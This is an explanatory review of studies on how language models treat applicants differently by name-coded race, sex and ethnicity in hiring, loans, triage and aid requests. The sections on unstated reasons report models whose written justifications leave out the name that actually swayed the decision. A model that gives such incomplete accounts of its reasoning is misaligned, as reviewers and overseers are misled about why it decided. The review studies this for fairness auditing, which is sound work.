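Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was causing the gaps, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted it. Text from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in favour of Black-coded and female candidates.

Other wording can disadvantage the same groups. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) varied the language of job postings and had six small open models score how well each job suited a candidate. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-white candidates, and words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered women's. The prompts stated race and sex explicitly, so the results may not hold when only a name signals them. They suggest that an employer could change how a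 model treats applicants by rewriting the posting.

The newest models Karvonen and Marks tested date from May 2025. Gao and colleagues tested four models from 2026, but their results do not show how those models would respond to a fuller prompt.

### Searching for reasons that a model leaves out

Karvonen and Marks used keyword searches and GPT-4o as a reader to look for statements in models' written reasoning that a name had influenced the decision, and found none. They also examined Claude Sonnet 4 with its built-in reasoning switched on, in a setting where it favoured Black-coded and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. The decision changed with the name and pronouns for 63 résumés, and the written reasoning did not acknowledge race or sex for any of them.

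One of these résumés belonged to an IT specialist with a long military career. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the model judged the skills transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, the model rejected the application, citing the government background, an outdated résumé format and a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to test for bias by race and sex. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for biases so that it could also find factors nobody had thought to test. They applied their method to seven models and three tasks, using 1,336 résumés for a technology job at Meta, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications. The method has five steps.

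1. A language model reads 30 sample applications, but none of the decisions, and lists details that might sway a biased reader, such as the ethnic association of a name. For each detail it writes one instruction for strengthening it and one for weakening or reversing it.
2. A second model follows these instructions to produce two versions of each application. In one example, Geoffrey Sullivan becomes Keisha Sullivan in one version and Emily Sullivan in the other. A third model throws out factors whose edits change too much else, which eliminated nearly two-thirds of the factors proposed for hiring.
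3. The model under test reasons in writing about each version and then accepts or rejects it. The test starts with about 200 applications and adds more in stages.
4. McNemar's test compares the discordant pairs in each direction. The threshold for significance is stricter than usual because the method tests dozens of factors at once.
5. Another model reads the explanations in the discordant pairs. If more than 30 percent of the pairs contain an explanation that cites the factor as a reason, the method drops it. The same limit applies to the model's explanations for the unedited applications.

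The remaining factors change the model's decisions but seldom appear in its stated reasons. The table shows the results for names, with gaps in percentage points. The gaps favour Black-coded over white-coded names in hiring, and minority-coded names in the other two tasks. A range means the method found the same effect with more than one way of editing the name.

| Model | Hiring | Loans | University admissions |
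|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.3 | – | 5.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | – | – | 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8 to 3.4 | – | 2.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.7 to 3.1 | – | – |
| QwQ-32B | 3.5 to 3.6 | 2.2 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 to 3.7 | – | 4.6 |

The name may have had an effect even where there is a dash. The model may have cited the name too often to pass the filter, the effect may have been too small to detect, or the method may never have proposed that factor for that model. The same search found unstated preferences for women in five models in hiring and five in loans. It also found a few unstated preferences unrelated to identity. For example, both Gemma models approved more loans when the applicant wrote formally.

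Arcuschin and colleagues call their hiring figures lower bounds because their strict tests discard borderline results. The tests do miss some factors, but they can also exaggerate the gaps they detect, since a gap inflated by chance is more likely to pass. When the researchers reran one race factor on Gemma 3 12B with every résumé and no early stopping, the gap was 2.0 to 2.3 points in favour of Black-coded candidates. Edits about willingness to relocate shifted the same model's decisions by 2.2 to 3.1 points. Some of the race edits also added a detail such as membership of a historically Black fraternity, so not every result is due to the name alone.

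### What a reviewer can learn from an explanation

Because the threshold is 30 percent, "unstated" factors are rarely cited but may sometimes be. The exact threshold matters little because most factors fall well above or below it, and moving it to 20 or 40 percent would reclassify only about one factor in twenty. The model that checks the explanations is less dependable. It agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 examples. When it was wrong, it usually counted a passing mention as a reason, so some unstated factors would be missed.

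Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the method on a model to which they had given known biases. The method found 34 of the 40 biases they had told the model to conceal, and correctly set aside all 40 they had told it to state openly.

Suppose a recruiter reads the model's explanation for each rejection and overrules the unfair ones. The recruiter would probably accept the explanation for rejecting Todd Baker, because his résumé does show a government background and plain formatting, and a strict employer might care about both. Tamika Williams's résumé shows them too, but the recruiter never sees that version. A recruiter can spot a factual mistake or an irrelevant requirement in an explanation, but can't tell from it whether the model would have applied the same standard to someone else.

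The employer has to resubmit many applications under other names to find that out. A different answer for two versions of a single application could be due to chance, especially in Arcuschin and colleagues' test, which ran the models with some randomness and collected one answer per version.

Models differ in how openly they discuss identity. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race factor in 67.5 percent of its ordinary answers, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6 percent. Grok's reasoning contained remarks such as "Demographics: Shanice (likely underrepresented minority based on name)". In loan decisions, it sometimes added that such details were irrelevant. A reviewer can follow up on a remark like that, but it does not prove that the detail had no influence.

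In the one direct comparison, training a model to reason at length did not reduce the number of factors it left unstated. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct share a base model, but only QwQ-32B had that training, and each had three unstated factors on the loan task. Recruiters also may not look hard for problems. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with advice from a simulated AI that favoured some races. They followed its recommendations up to 90 percent of the time.

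### Fairness instructions

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt, which leaves the name visible and relies on the model to disregard it. Earlier experiments found this effective, and the gaps were close to zero with Karvonen and Marks's simple prompt. When they added the company details, no instruction worked reliably across models.

The second of their four instructions explicitly forbids favouring either historically disadvantaged groups or others, and warns of legal consequences. With Meta's details in the prompt, Mistral favoured Black-coded candidates by 4.1 points under this instruction and by 14.4 under the short legal reminder. The order was reversed for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which favoured them by 10.8 points under the explicit ban and 6.3 under the reminder. GPT-4o's smallest gap in their favour, 1.3 points, came under the reminder. An employer could therefore choose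 an instruction that works for one model and lose most of the benefit by switching to another.

Every run included one of the instructions, so the experiment can't show how large the gaps would have been without any. The instructions may have reduced the gaps without eliminating them.

Asking models to justify their verdicts is no more dependable. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, had 18 models judge résumés with and without first writing a two- or three-sentence explanation. The differences between groups grew slightly on average when models gave an explanation. Some models improved and others got worse, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

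### Removing names

Deleting every name before the model reads the application necessarily removes the name's effect, and current tools can do this well. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* used an open-source OpenAI filter that replaced Japanese candidates' names with a placeholder and missed none.

The filter also has to remove pronouns and email addresses, and run before the first model does. Nghiem and colleagues found that names change the evaluative language in résumé summaries, so deleting the name from a finished summary would leave that language in place.

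A résumé without a name can still suggest the applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added one line about membership in a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). With details about Meta in the prompt, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured the applicants from Howard and Morehouse by 7.6 points on average. A college also signals prestige and region, so race may not explain all of that gap.

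Tan and colleagues tested this more broadly with 4,100 résumés for jobs in Singapore. None had a name, but most had languages, hobbies, club activities and volunteer work typical of one of four ethnic groups and one sex. The models identified both ethnicity and sex almost perfectly. Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 score of 0.97 for ethnicity when all these details were included, where 1 means every guess is right and no case is missed. The score was about as high with only the languages, but fell to 0.13 without the languages. Activities and hobbies were the main clues to sex.

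The same details influenced decisions. When models compared each résumé with a version that lacked these details, the win rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Résumés typical of Chinese men did best, and those typical of Malay and Indian candidates did worst. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose strongly stereotyped details, so these figures show how models can respond to obvious clues and don't measure how often real applicants lose out.

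Models can often still infer an applicant's background when the languages are deleted as well. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave all 620 of their Australian résumés the same language entry, English, and varied only the sentences about community work and interests. Nine open models, including Google's Gemma 4 from 2026, still identified the intended background about 76 percent of the time. They were always right when the clues were obvious, but when the clues were faint, their accuracy ranged from 9 percent for the weakest model to 69 percent for the strongest.

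However, a candidate's background had almost no effect on the models' scores. Averaged over the minority groups, scores differed from those of Anglo candidates by less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. The yes-or-no decisions are less informative, because all the candidates were well qualified and most models accepted every one. Chen and Xiao's result shows that a model can recognise an applicant's background without acting on it, but the results from Singapore show that models may still act on it, at least when the clues are strong.

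Applicants who use a language model to write their résumés may unknowingly add clues to their sex. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés that models had written for male and female candidates. After the researchers removed identifying details and made the wording gender-neutral, a small set of recurring words still revealed the candidate's sex. Qwen, for example, repeatedly used "ergebnisorientiert" (results-oriented) for men. Ethnicity was much harder to infer.

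Deleting every hobby, club and college would remove more clues to an applicant's ethnicity or sex, but also information that an employer may legitimately want. Removing names therefore eliminates the effect of the name itself but only partly prevents discrimination by ethnicity or sex.

### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks's own remedy edits the model's activations, the lists of several thousand numbers that each layer uses to represent each word or word fragment. Each list can be pictured as a point in space. Texts about Black-coded candidates produce one cloud of points and texts about white-coded candidates another, and the line between the centres of the two clouds gives a "race direction". The edit moves every point along that direction until it is level with the midpoint between the two centres, and leaves its position in all other directions unchanged.

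In symbols, let *v* be the point, *u* an arrow of length one in the race direction and *b* the position of the midpoint along it. The edited point is

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where v · u measures how far along the race direction the point lies. Take a space with only two dimensions, where the horizontal axis is race and the vertical axis is experience. The white-coded cloud is centred at 2 on the horizontal axis and the Black-coded cloud at 6, so the midpoint is 4. One résumé lands at (3, 3) under a white-coded name and at (5, 3) under a Black-coded name. The edit moves both to (4, 3). Later steps can no longer tell them apart, but the experience score is intact.

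In a real model, the race direction has components along thousands of axes, and it may not be at right angles to the direction for every trait an employer cares about. If it partly overlaps with the direction for experience, the edit also changes how the model represents experience.

Karvonen and Marks calculated one direction for race and one for sex, from short invented scenarios instead of résumés, and applied the edit at every layer and every word. With Meta's details in the prompt, Mistral's average race gap went from 11.6 points in favour of Black-coded candidates to 0.6 in favour of white-coded ones. Gemma-3 12B's fell from 10.3 points to 0.2, still in favour of Black-coded candidates. The edit also worked on the college test, although the directions came from scenarios that didn't mention colleges. Mistral's gap went from 7.6 points in favour of Howard and Morehouse to 1.0 in favour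 of Georgetown and Emory. This is the best evidence that the models had been responding to race in that test.

Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining gaps are always below 2.5 points, but this holds only for averages over the four instructions. In single runs Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points and applicants from Georgetown and Emory by 4.5.

The edit can also change how many people get an interview. In Mistral, it closed the gap by lowering the interview rate of Black-coded candidates from 45.5 to 32.7 percent, while the white-coded rate stayed at about 33 percent. In Gemma-3 12B, both rates rose to about 67 percent, from 58.6 percent for Black-coded candidates and 48.3 percent for white-coded ones. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but the 10-point gap in Gemma-3 12B could have closed without both rates rising. An employer would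 have to check the overall interview rate after the edit as well as the gap.

Most of the models lost little general ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Mistral lost 0.1 points, Gemma-2 27B 0.5, Gemma-3 27B 1.1 and Gemma-3 12B 3.7. A cruder edit, which sets the position along the race direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

Later methods let the user adjust the strength of the edit. *DSO* (2025) does this for models that judge photographs, including in a hiring task. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) recommends trying a range of strengths and measuring both fairness and accuracy at each, because improving one usually reduces the other.

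A change in a model's output also doesn't prove that the underlying information has been removed from its activations. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested this on Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023. A common steering method, which adds a fixed vector to the activations, made the model favour words for the other sex in 92.6 percent of cases. But a simple classifier could then recover the original sex from the activations 99.3 percent of the time, up from 78.1 percent before the change. A new method reduced this to 63.3 percent, but made information about the person's profession 6.7 points less accurate.

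All of these edits require access to a model's activations while it runs, so Karvonen and Marks could apply theirs only to the four open models. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini run on their developers' servers and return only text. An employer that rents one of these can write instructions and delete names, but must rely on the developer for any change to the model's internals. An employer that runs an open model can edit the activations itself, but must calculate new directions whenever it changes models.

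## Agents deciding on jobs, loans and emergency care

Most experiments so far concern job applicants. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) used name swaps to test models on job applicants, loan applications and emergency patients. They also tested whether a name matters more when the model takes a step such as reasoning or asking for more information before it decides. In hiring, some models gave slightly lower scores to white-male-coded names. In lending and in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, they found no reliable difference between groups. The researchers also found an error in their first draft, where random variation had looked like discrimination.

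### One call per decision

The researchers wrote 48 short fictional cases describing 24 job candidates, 12 loan applicants and 12 emergency patients. The texts contain no names, pronouns, ages or places. The researchers then made a matched set of six versions of each case by adding a male or female name coded as white, Black or Hispanic.

For a job candidate, the model decided whether to offer an interview and gave a score from 0 to 100. For a loan applicant, it approved or refused the loan and chose one of five interest-rate tiers. For a patient, it decided whether to call for urgent evaluation and picked one of five levels of urgency. The score, tier or level can reveal a difference that the yes-or-no decision doesn't, such as when two borrowers both get a loan but one gets it at a higher interest rate.

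The prompt ended with one of five instructions:

- decide directly;
- reason step by step, then decide;
- simulate a panel in which an advocate and a sceptical reviewer argue until they agree;
- decide now, or first request one more piece of information, such as a reference check;
- apply the criteria uniformly, then decide (a control about as long as the reasoning instruction).

Each of these conditions, including the panel, is a single call to one model, and no tools run. A model that requests a reference check receives nothing and has to give its decision in the same answer. The study therefore tests how an instruction changes a decision, but it can't show what happens when an agent works through several steps.

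The answer format weakens even that test because it had fields for the decision and the score but none for text. Llama 3.1 8B has no separate reasoning stage, so it had nowhere to write out its reasoning or the panel's argument before answering. The other models ran at a low reasoning setting.

The study tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B in all three domains under all five instructions. For two other Anthropic models, from the Sonnet and Fable lines, it has complete results only for hiring, with the direct and panel instructions. That makes 34 combinations of model, domain and instruction, which the study calls cells. The researchers collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026, including repeat runs of every cell.

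### How six names can look like discrimination

In repeat runs with identical input, Haiku returned the same score 35 percent of the time, Sonnet 45 percent and Fable 56 percent. Llama, which ran at temperature zero, did so 97 percent of the time. Scores for six names would therefore differ in most models even if the names had no influence.

In their first draft, Morla and colleagues subtracted the lowest of the six scores from the highest and averaged this spread over all cases. They compared the average spread with the noise floor, the average difference between two runs of the same input. The spread was about 2.4 times the noise floor, which they took as evidence of substantial disparity.

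The comparison was unfair because the gap between the highest and lowest of six numbers is nearly always wider than the gap between two. Even when all the dice are fair, two differ by about 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six differ by about 4.1.

The same thing happens with scores. Say that repeated scores for one application follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. Statisticians have long had tables of the average spread to expect:

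two runs: 1.128 × 4 ≈ 4.5 points

six runs: 2.534 × 4 ≈ 10.1 points

The ratio is 2.25 with no discrimination at all, so nearly all of the 2.4 in the first draft was an artefact.

The error doesn't depend on the bell curve. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that a single score is *x* or lower. The average spread of *k* scores is then

∫ [1 − *F*(*x*)ᵏ − (1 − *F*(*x*))ᵏ] d*x*

A value *x* lies inside the spread unless all the scores fall below it or all fall above it. The two subtracted terms are the probabilities of those two events, and the integral adds up the remaining probability over every possible *x*. With more scores, they are less likely to all fall on the same side of *x*, so the average spread grows.

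Flip rates have the same problem if an auditor counts every matched set in which the six decisions are not unanimous. Suppose a model accepts a certain application at random 10 percent of the time, whatever the name. Two runs will disagree 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), but six runs will fail to agree 47 percent of the time (1 − 0.1⁶ − 0.9⁶). The second figure is 2.6 times the first. For this reason the study prefers to compare two groups at a time, as the flip rate does elsewhere in this field. (The measure comes from an earlier study of AI systems that check the quality of contact-centre calls.)

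The remedy is to compare the spread of the six observed scores with the spread that noise alone would produce in six scores. To estimate the latter, Morla and colleagues measured how far repeated scores for the same case and name strayed from their average, drew sets of six from these deviations, and adjusted each set to match how noisy the case was. In hiring with the direct instruction, Haiku's six scores for one candidate spanned an average of 11.6 points on a 100-point scale, while noise alone would have produced a span of about 11.8.

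Across 40 comparisons, some of which used overlapping data, the old method put the spread above the noise floor in 32 and the corrected method did so in 10. Most of those 10 involve Llama, which repeats itself so exactly that its noise floor is close to zero. Dividing by such a small number gives huge, meaningless ratios.

After the researchers set such cases aside, two of the 34 cells still had a spread clearly wider than noise. Both were for Llama, one in hiring with the reasoning instruction and the other in lending with the option to request information. The same groups did not consistently come out ahead from case to case in either cell, and the noise floor was unreliable even for these two.

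### Shuffling the names

A wide spread in scores is weak evidence of discrimination, because the spread is the same whichever name scores lowest. If a different group comes last each time, no group is at a systematic disadvantage. The study's main test therefore checks whether the groups rank in a consistent order.

The test assumes that if the names have no influence, the six scores for a case could have landed on the six names in any order. A computer shuffles the scores among the names within each case, averages each group's scores over all cases, and records the gap between the highest and lowest average. It does this 10,000 times. If very few of the shuffled gaps are as large as the real one, the names probably made a difference. Shuffling only within each case keeps a strong candidate's high scores with that candidate.

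Consistency can make even a tiny difference detectable. If luck alone decided who came last, the chance that the same group would come last in five cases out of five is 1 in 1,296, whether it trails by one point or by twenty. (The spread would be useless in this test, since shuffling six scores never changes the highest or the lowest.)

Four of the 34 cells remained significant after correction for the number of tests, all in hiring. A spread ratio of 1 means the six scores vary as much as noise alone would produce.

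| Model and instruction | Spread ratio | Corrected p-value | Lowest selection rate as a share of the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, direct | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 0.79 | 0.005 | 0.97 |
| Fable, panel | 0.99 | 0.011 | 0.94 |
| Sonnet, panel | 0.90 | 0.042 | 0.88 |

In these four cells, the highest and lowest group averages differed by 1.44 to 2.67 points on the 100-point scale. White-male-coded names had the lowest average in all four. A 2-point shift is too small to noticeably widen the spread of six noisy scores, which is why all four ratios are below 1.

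The number of significant cells depends somewhat on the correction for multiple tests. Morla and colleagues changed their rule after seeing that some data would count twice. Six cells would have been significant under the original rule, and three under a stricter one.

The direction is also less certain than the table suggests. The shuffling test shows that the order of the groups is unlikely to be chance, but not which group is responsible. To check the direction, the researchers compared the 12 hiring cases they began with and the 12 they added later. White-male-coded names came last in both halves, and the researchers put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.028, or 1 in 36. That figure assumes someone had named the group in advance. The probability that both halves would put the same group last by chance, whichever group it was, is 1 in 6, so their agreement is weak evidence.

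Two results for Haiku just missed statistical significance, and a different group scored lowest in each. White-male-coded names scored lowest when Haiku had the option to request information, while Black-male-coded names scored lowest when it was given the reasoning instruction. With the reasoning instruction, the gap between the highest and lowest groups was 4.54 points, the largest in the study.

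Still, a small disadvantage for white-male-coded names fits Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no test, where most later models slightly favoured women and Black-coded names. But the larger replication in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) used the same profiles and had null results.

### What the lending and triage results are worth

Haiku approved 94 percent of the loan applications meant to be borderline and 36 percent of those meant to be clear refusals, so a name could have made little difference to its decisions. Llama is the better test because it approved 56 percent of the borderline loans, and its scores still showed no consistent ranking of the groups. A large effect in lending is therefore unlikely for Llama, though the test could have missed a moderate one.

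The triage results are weaker. Haiku called for urgent evaluation in only 19 percent of the borderline cases and Llama in 16 percent. A clinician who reviewed the cases also objected to the yes-or-no question, because triage puts patients in order and doesn't turn anyone away. The five-level urgency score is closer to the real task, and it showed no consistent difference either.

### The one failure of the four-fifths rule

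When Sonnet decided directly on job candidates, it advanced 50.0 percent of white-male-coded applications and 64.6 percent of Black-female-coded ones. The ratio is

0.500 / 0.646 = 0.774

which is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. No other cell failed.

Each group received 48 decisions, from 24 candidates with two runs each, so the two rates correspond to 24 and 31 interviews. One more interview for the white-male-coded names would have raised the ratio to 25/31, or 0.81, and Sonnet would have passed. The rule does not account for chance, and with so few decisions it will sometimes flag a difference that would disappear if the test were repeated.

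More data on the same 24 profiles would not resolve this, because the ratio also depends on the mix of applicants. The researchers wrote 8 candidates who should clearly get an interview, 10 borderline ones and 6 who clearly should not. Suppose Sonnet accepted all the clearly strong candidates, rejected all the clearly weak ones, and treated the names differently only in the borderline cases. The white-male-coded names would then get 16 interviews from the strong cases and 8 from the borderline ones, and the Black-female-coded names would get 16 and 15. With twice as many strong candidates, the totals would be 40 and 47, and the ratio would rise to 0.85, so the model would pass the test without any change in its behavior.

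A real employer's ratio also reflects differences between the groups of people who apply, which this design removes by giving every group the same 24 profiles. Adverse impact depends on an employer's actual applicants and decisions. If an employer uses Sonnet this way, the ratio of 0.774 is a reason to check its records of both, but can't replace them.

### Did the extra instructions make a difference?

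Morla and colleagues found that disparities did not grow steadily as the instructions became more elaborate, contrary to their prediction. Two of the four significant cells used the direct instruction and two used the panel, and Haiku's spread ratios stayed in a narrow band. The longer control instruction made no visible difference.

The study was too small to rule out that a disadvantage grows from one instruction to the next. With 24 cases and two runs, the shuffling test would have a 98 percent chance of detecting a shift in one group's scores of 0.8 standard deviations of the noise, but only a 66 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.5. If the standard deviation is 4 points, the test would miss a 2-point disadvantage about a third of the time. Detecting growth takes even more data because it requires comparing two uncertain gaps. The researchers recommend at least 36 cases with three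 runs each.

Because the models could request more information, they could also have treated people unequally by asking for more evidence about some than about others. In hiring, Haiku requested more information for 17 percent of Black-female-coded applications and 10 percent of white-male-coded ones, a difference well within what chance would produce. Llama requested more in 42 to 50 percent of hiring decisions, so an employer that supplied the information would have to do so much more often with Llama than with Haiku.

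### Workflows with several real steps

Small biases add up over several steps only if the steps favour the same group. Suppose instead that changing the name changes the decision for 5 percent of applicants at each of three independent steps, and that these changes favour each group equally often. The name will then affect at least one decision for about 14 percent of applicants, but the callback gap between groups will be zero.

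Several of the experiments below cover parts of a hiring workflow, but none follows matched applications through all of it. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) tested the search step, in which programs rank candidate profiles by how well they match a query. It gave all 50 candidates in a pool the same name, then replaced that name with another for all of them. The order should have stayed the same because every name changed in the same way, but a different candidate came first in 45.5 percent of trials. The set of the top ten changed in only 9.4 percent, so the effect depends on how many candidates go on to the next step. This design measures instability and can't show whether one group benefits.

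The study by Nghiem and colleagues comes closest to testing a chain of models with matched names. One model summarized each résumé in three factual sentences and one assessing how well the person suited the job. A second model used the summary to score the candidate's fit from 1 to 10. The summaries almost never contained the person's name, so the name could affect the score only through the first model's choice of words.

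The experiment compared three versions of the second step, each with 5,000 matched sets of eight names. The table gives the flip rate for pairs of names when a score of 6 is enough to pass. Google's small model Gemma wrote the summaries.

| What the second model read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé itself | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the assessing sentence | 8.8% | 10.2% |
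| The full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the judges read the résumés directly, some groups scored consistently higher than others. When GPT-4o-mini read only the assessing sentence, that advantage disappeared, but the flip rate rose by more than half. Reading the full summary instead of the résumé led to fewer flips with GPT-4o-mini and more with Gemma, so adding a step doesn't always make decisions less stable.

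Much of the instability would exist even if the name stayed the same. Nghiem and colleagues found that in 72 to 88 percent of the cases where a new name altered the assessing sentence most, rerunning the model with the same name also produced an unusually large change. An employer can find doubtful cases cheaply by running each application twice and having a person review those with very different results.

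Adding exchanges between agents also changes who is selected. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) gave one agent the job posting and another the résumé, and let them question each other before deciding, which took a median of eight model calls. They compared this with a single call on 191 borderline applications, adjusting the single call's cutoff so that both methods passed similar numbers. With GPT-5.5, the single call passed 43 applications in all three runs and the two agents passed 36, but only 24 were on both lists. The study didn't vary names by group, so it can't show whether the change helps or hurts any group.

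Debate between models can reduce or increase bias. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, had groups of three models discuss people's income or credit risk until they agreed. The profiles stated each person's sex, and one measure of bias was the difference in accuracy between men and women. In one group, the three models had differences of 0.108 to 0.115 on their own and about 0.135 together. In another, one model had a difference of 0.158 on its own and the other two had smaller differences, but the group's difference was 0.080 after one form of debate.

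Across all the groups, this difference typically shrank by 3 percent for income and 8 percent for credit. In the worst 5 percent of comparisons, it grew by at least 38 percent for income and 45 percent for credit. Some of this is probably chance, since the income test used only 488 people, but the results don't support the hope that several models will reliably correct one another.

*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of bias growing from one agent to the next. Each agent divided 100 percent of its preference among three people of different age, race and sex after reading the reasoning of the agents before it. The preferences became more lopsided along the chain with all eight models tested. An early agent's slight and perhaps random preference came with a written justification, which later agents treated as evidence. *The Social Cost of Intelligence*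 (2025) likewise reports that communication between agents spread and strengthened stereotypes on three standard tests of bias. However, Li and colleagues' prompts told the agents to consider age, race and gender. Their experiment therefore shows how a preference can grow once an agent has voiced it, but provides little evidence of how often a name alone would start one.

When several agents share a bias, their combined effect can exceed the sum of their separate effects. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, secretly told agents to favour one sex when predicting which students would fail a course. One agent explained patterns in the data, another made predictions, and a third, the judge, settled any disagreement between that prediction and that of an ordinary statistical model. The researchers measured how far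 the instruction shifted predicted failure rates in favour of women. With Gemini 3, instructing one agent at a time produced shifts of 7.7, 10.3 and 0.8 percentage points, or 18.8 in total, while instructing all three at once produced a shift of 36.6 points.

Wu and colleagues describe this as a pattern across models, but their figures for the same mathematics course support it for only two of the five. The combined shift was slightly above the sum for GPT-5.4 and well below it for Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.6+. The statistical model explains part of the difference between one biased agent and three. When only the predicting agent had the instruction, adding the statistical model and the judge reduced the shift by 74 percent on average, because the system used the statistical model's answer whenever it agreed with the predicting agent's. When more agents had the instruction,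 the two disagreed more often, and each disagreement went to a judge with the same bias.

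## Aid requests, and how the form of the question changes the result

Six research teams reached different conclusions about GPT-3.5, but they also used different names, tasks and materials, so their results can't show which of these caused the disagreement. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) kept the names and materials the same and varied the question. Fourteen models judged requests for charitable aid in three ways: rating a single request, ranking several side by side, and dividing $10,000 among them. Minority-coded names received slightly higher ratings than white-coded ones, but some were ranked slightly lower. Two months later, in September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage and didn't find it.

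### One request for rent

Lukk wrote 75 short appeals by hand, using about 1.3 million real campaigns on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe as a guide. The appeals cover fifteen situations, five each for medical bills, rent and education. Each situation has five versions, each with a different cause of need. Combining the 75 appeals with four ethnic groups and two sexes makes 600 requests.

In one request, the applicant gives a name, asks for help with the rent and explains that they had relied on a car to get to work. The request's next paragraph differs between versions.

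| Version | What happened |
|---|---|
| No cause | The applicant has been without reliable transport |
| Outside cause | A car accident did damage that the applicant can't afford to repair |
| Own choice | The applicant put off having engine trouble checked, and the car broke down |
| Stigmatised cause | The applicant got a drunk-driving charge and had an accident |
| Stigmatised cause with a remedy | The same, but the applicant takes responsibility and has started counselling |

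In all five versions, the applicant has lost most of their shifts, is two months behind on rent and fears eviction. The versions are based on research on which welfare claimants the public considers deserving. People tend to judge claimants more harshly if they seem to have caused their own hardship.

The name is the only sign of ethnicity or sex, and the same request might come from Emily Johnson, Aisha Washington, Maria Reyes or Young Kim. Lukk took 40 full names from a survey whose respondents had rated how competent and hard-working each name sounded. Lukk chose names so that the groups had similar average ratings, because an effect of perceived competence could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of ethnicity.

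### Rating and ranking

The prompts were short and gave the models no role. The models had to judge "funding priority" and answer only in numbers. The fourteen models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, as well as smaller and open ones, and ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning. The table compares each group with white-coded names, averaged over the models, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

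| Group | Rating from 1 to 5 | Position in a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Black-coded | 0.09 points higher (0.05 to 0.14) | no detectable difference |
| Hispanic-coded | 0.06 points higher (0.02 to 0.11) | 0.044 lower (from 0.002 higher to 0.090 lower) |
| Asian-coded | 0.05 points higher (0.005 to 0.09) | 0.067 lower (0.017 to 0.116) |

These differences are small. An advantage of 0.09 points would result if one Black-coded request in eleven were rated one point higher. A penalty of 0.067 positions would result if an Asian-coded applicant who should have ranked immediately ahead of the white-coded one ranked immediately behind in one list out of 30.

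The reversal is also narrow, because only Asian-coded names have a statistically significant effect in both directions, and their rating advantage is barely distinguishable from zero. Black-coded names have the largest advantage in the ratings but no penalty in the rankings, so their advantage disappears instead of reversing.

The ranking task did not allow ties, so models had no valid way to treat two people equally. Some models gave ties anyway, which Lukk counted as invalid. They did so in 6.8 percent of the lists where four requests differed only in the ethnicity of the name, but in 0.06 percent of the lists where the requests had different stories. Counting the ties as zero difference reduces the penalty for Asian-coded names only from 0.067 to 0.065 positions.

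### Dividing the money in transparent and disguised audits

In its transparent audit, Lukk listed four copies of one request, each under a name from a different ethnic group. In its disguised audit, each of the four applicants told a different story. Because a more sympathetic story may attract more money regardless of the name, Lukk balanced names and stories across sets of four lists. The numbers below stand for the four stories.

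| List | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
| B | Black, 3 | White, 4 | Asian, 1 | Hispanic, 2 |
| C | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 3 | White, 2 | Black, 1 |
| D | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 | Black, 4 | White, 3 |

Across the set of lists, each of the four groups appears once with every story and once in every position, so a sad story or a place at the top helps all the groups equally. No single list looks like a test of discrimination.

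In the transparent lists, where the requests differed only in the name, most models gave everyone the same amount, and the median model did so 100 percent of the time. The main exception was Grok 4.20, which split the money equally in only about a third of the lists that varied ethnicity. In the disguised lists, the median model split the money equally 2 percent of the time when ethnicity varied and 28 percent of the time when sex varied.

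The average gap between white-coded names and the other groups was $36 in transparent audits and $121 in disguised ones. The average gap between men and women was $25 and $102, respectively. With $10,000 split among four people, the average award is $2,500, so a gap of $121 is about 5 percent of it.

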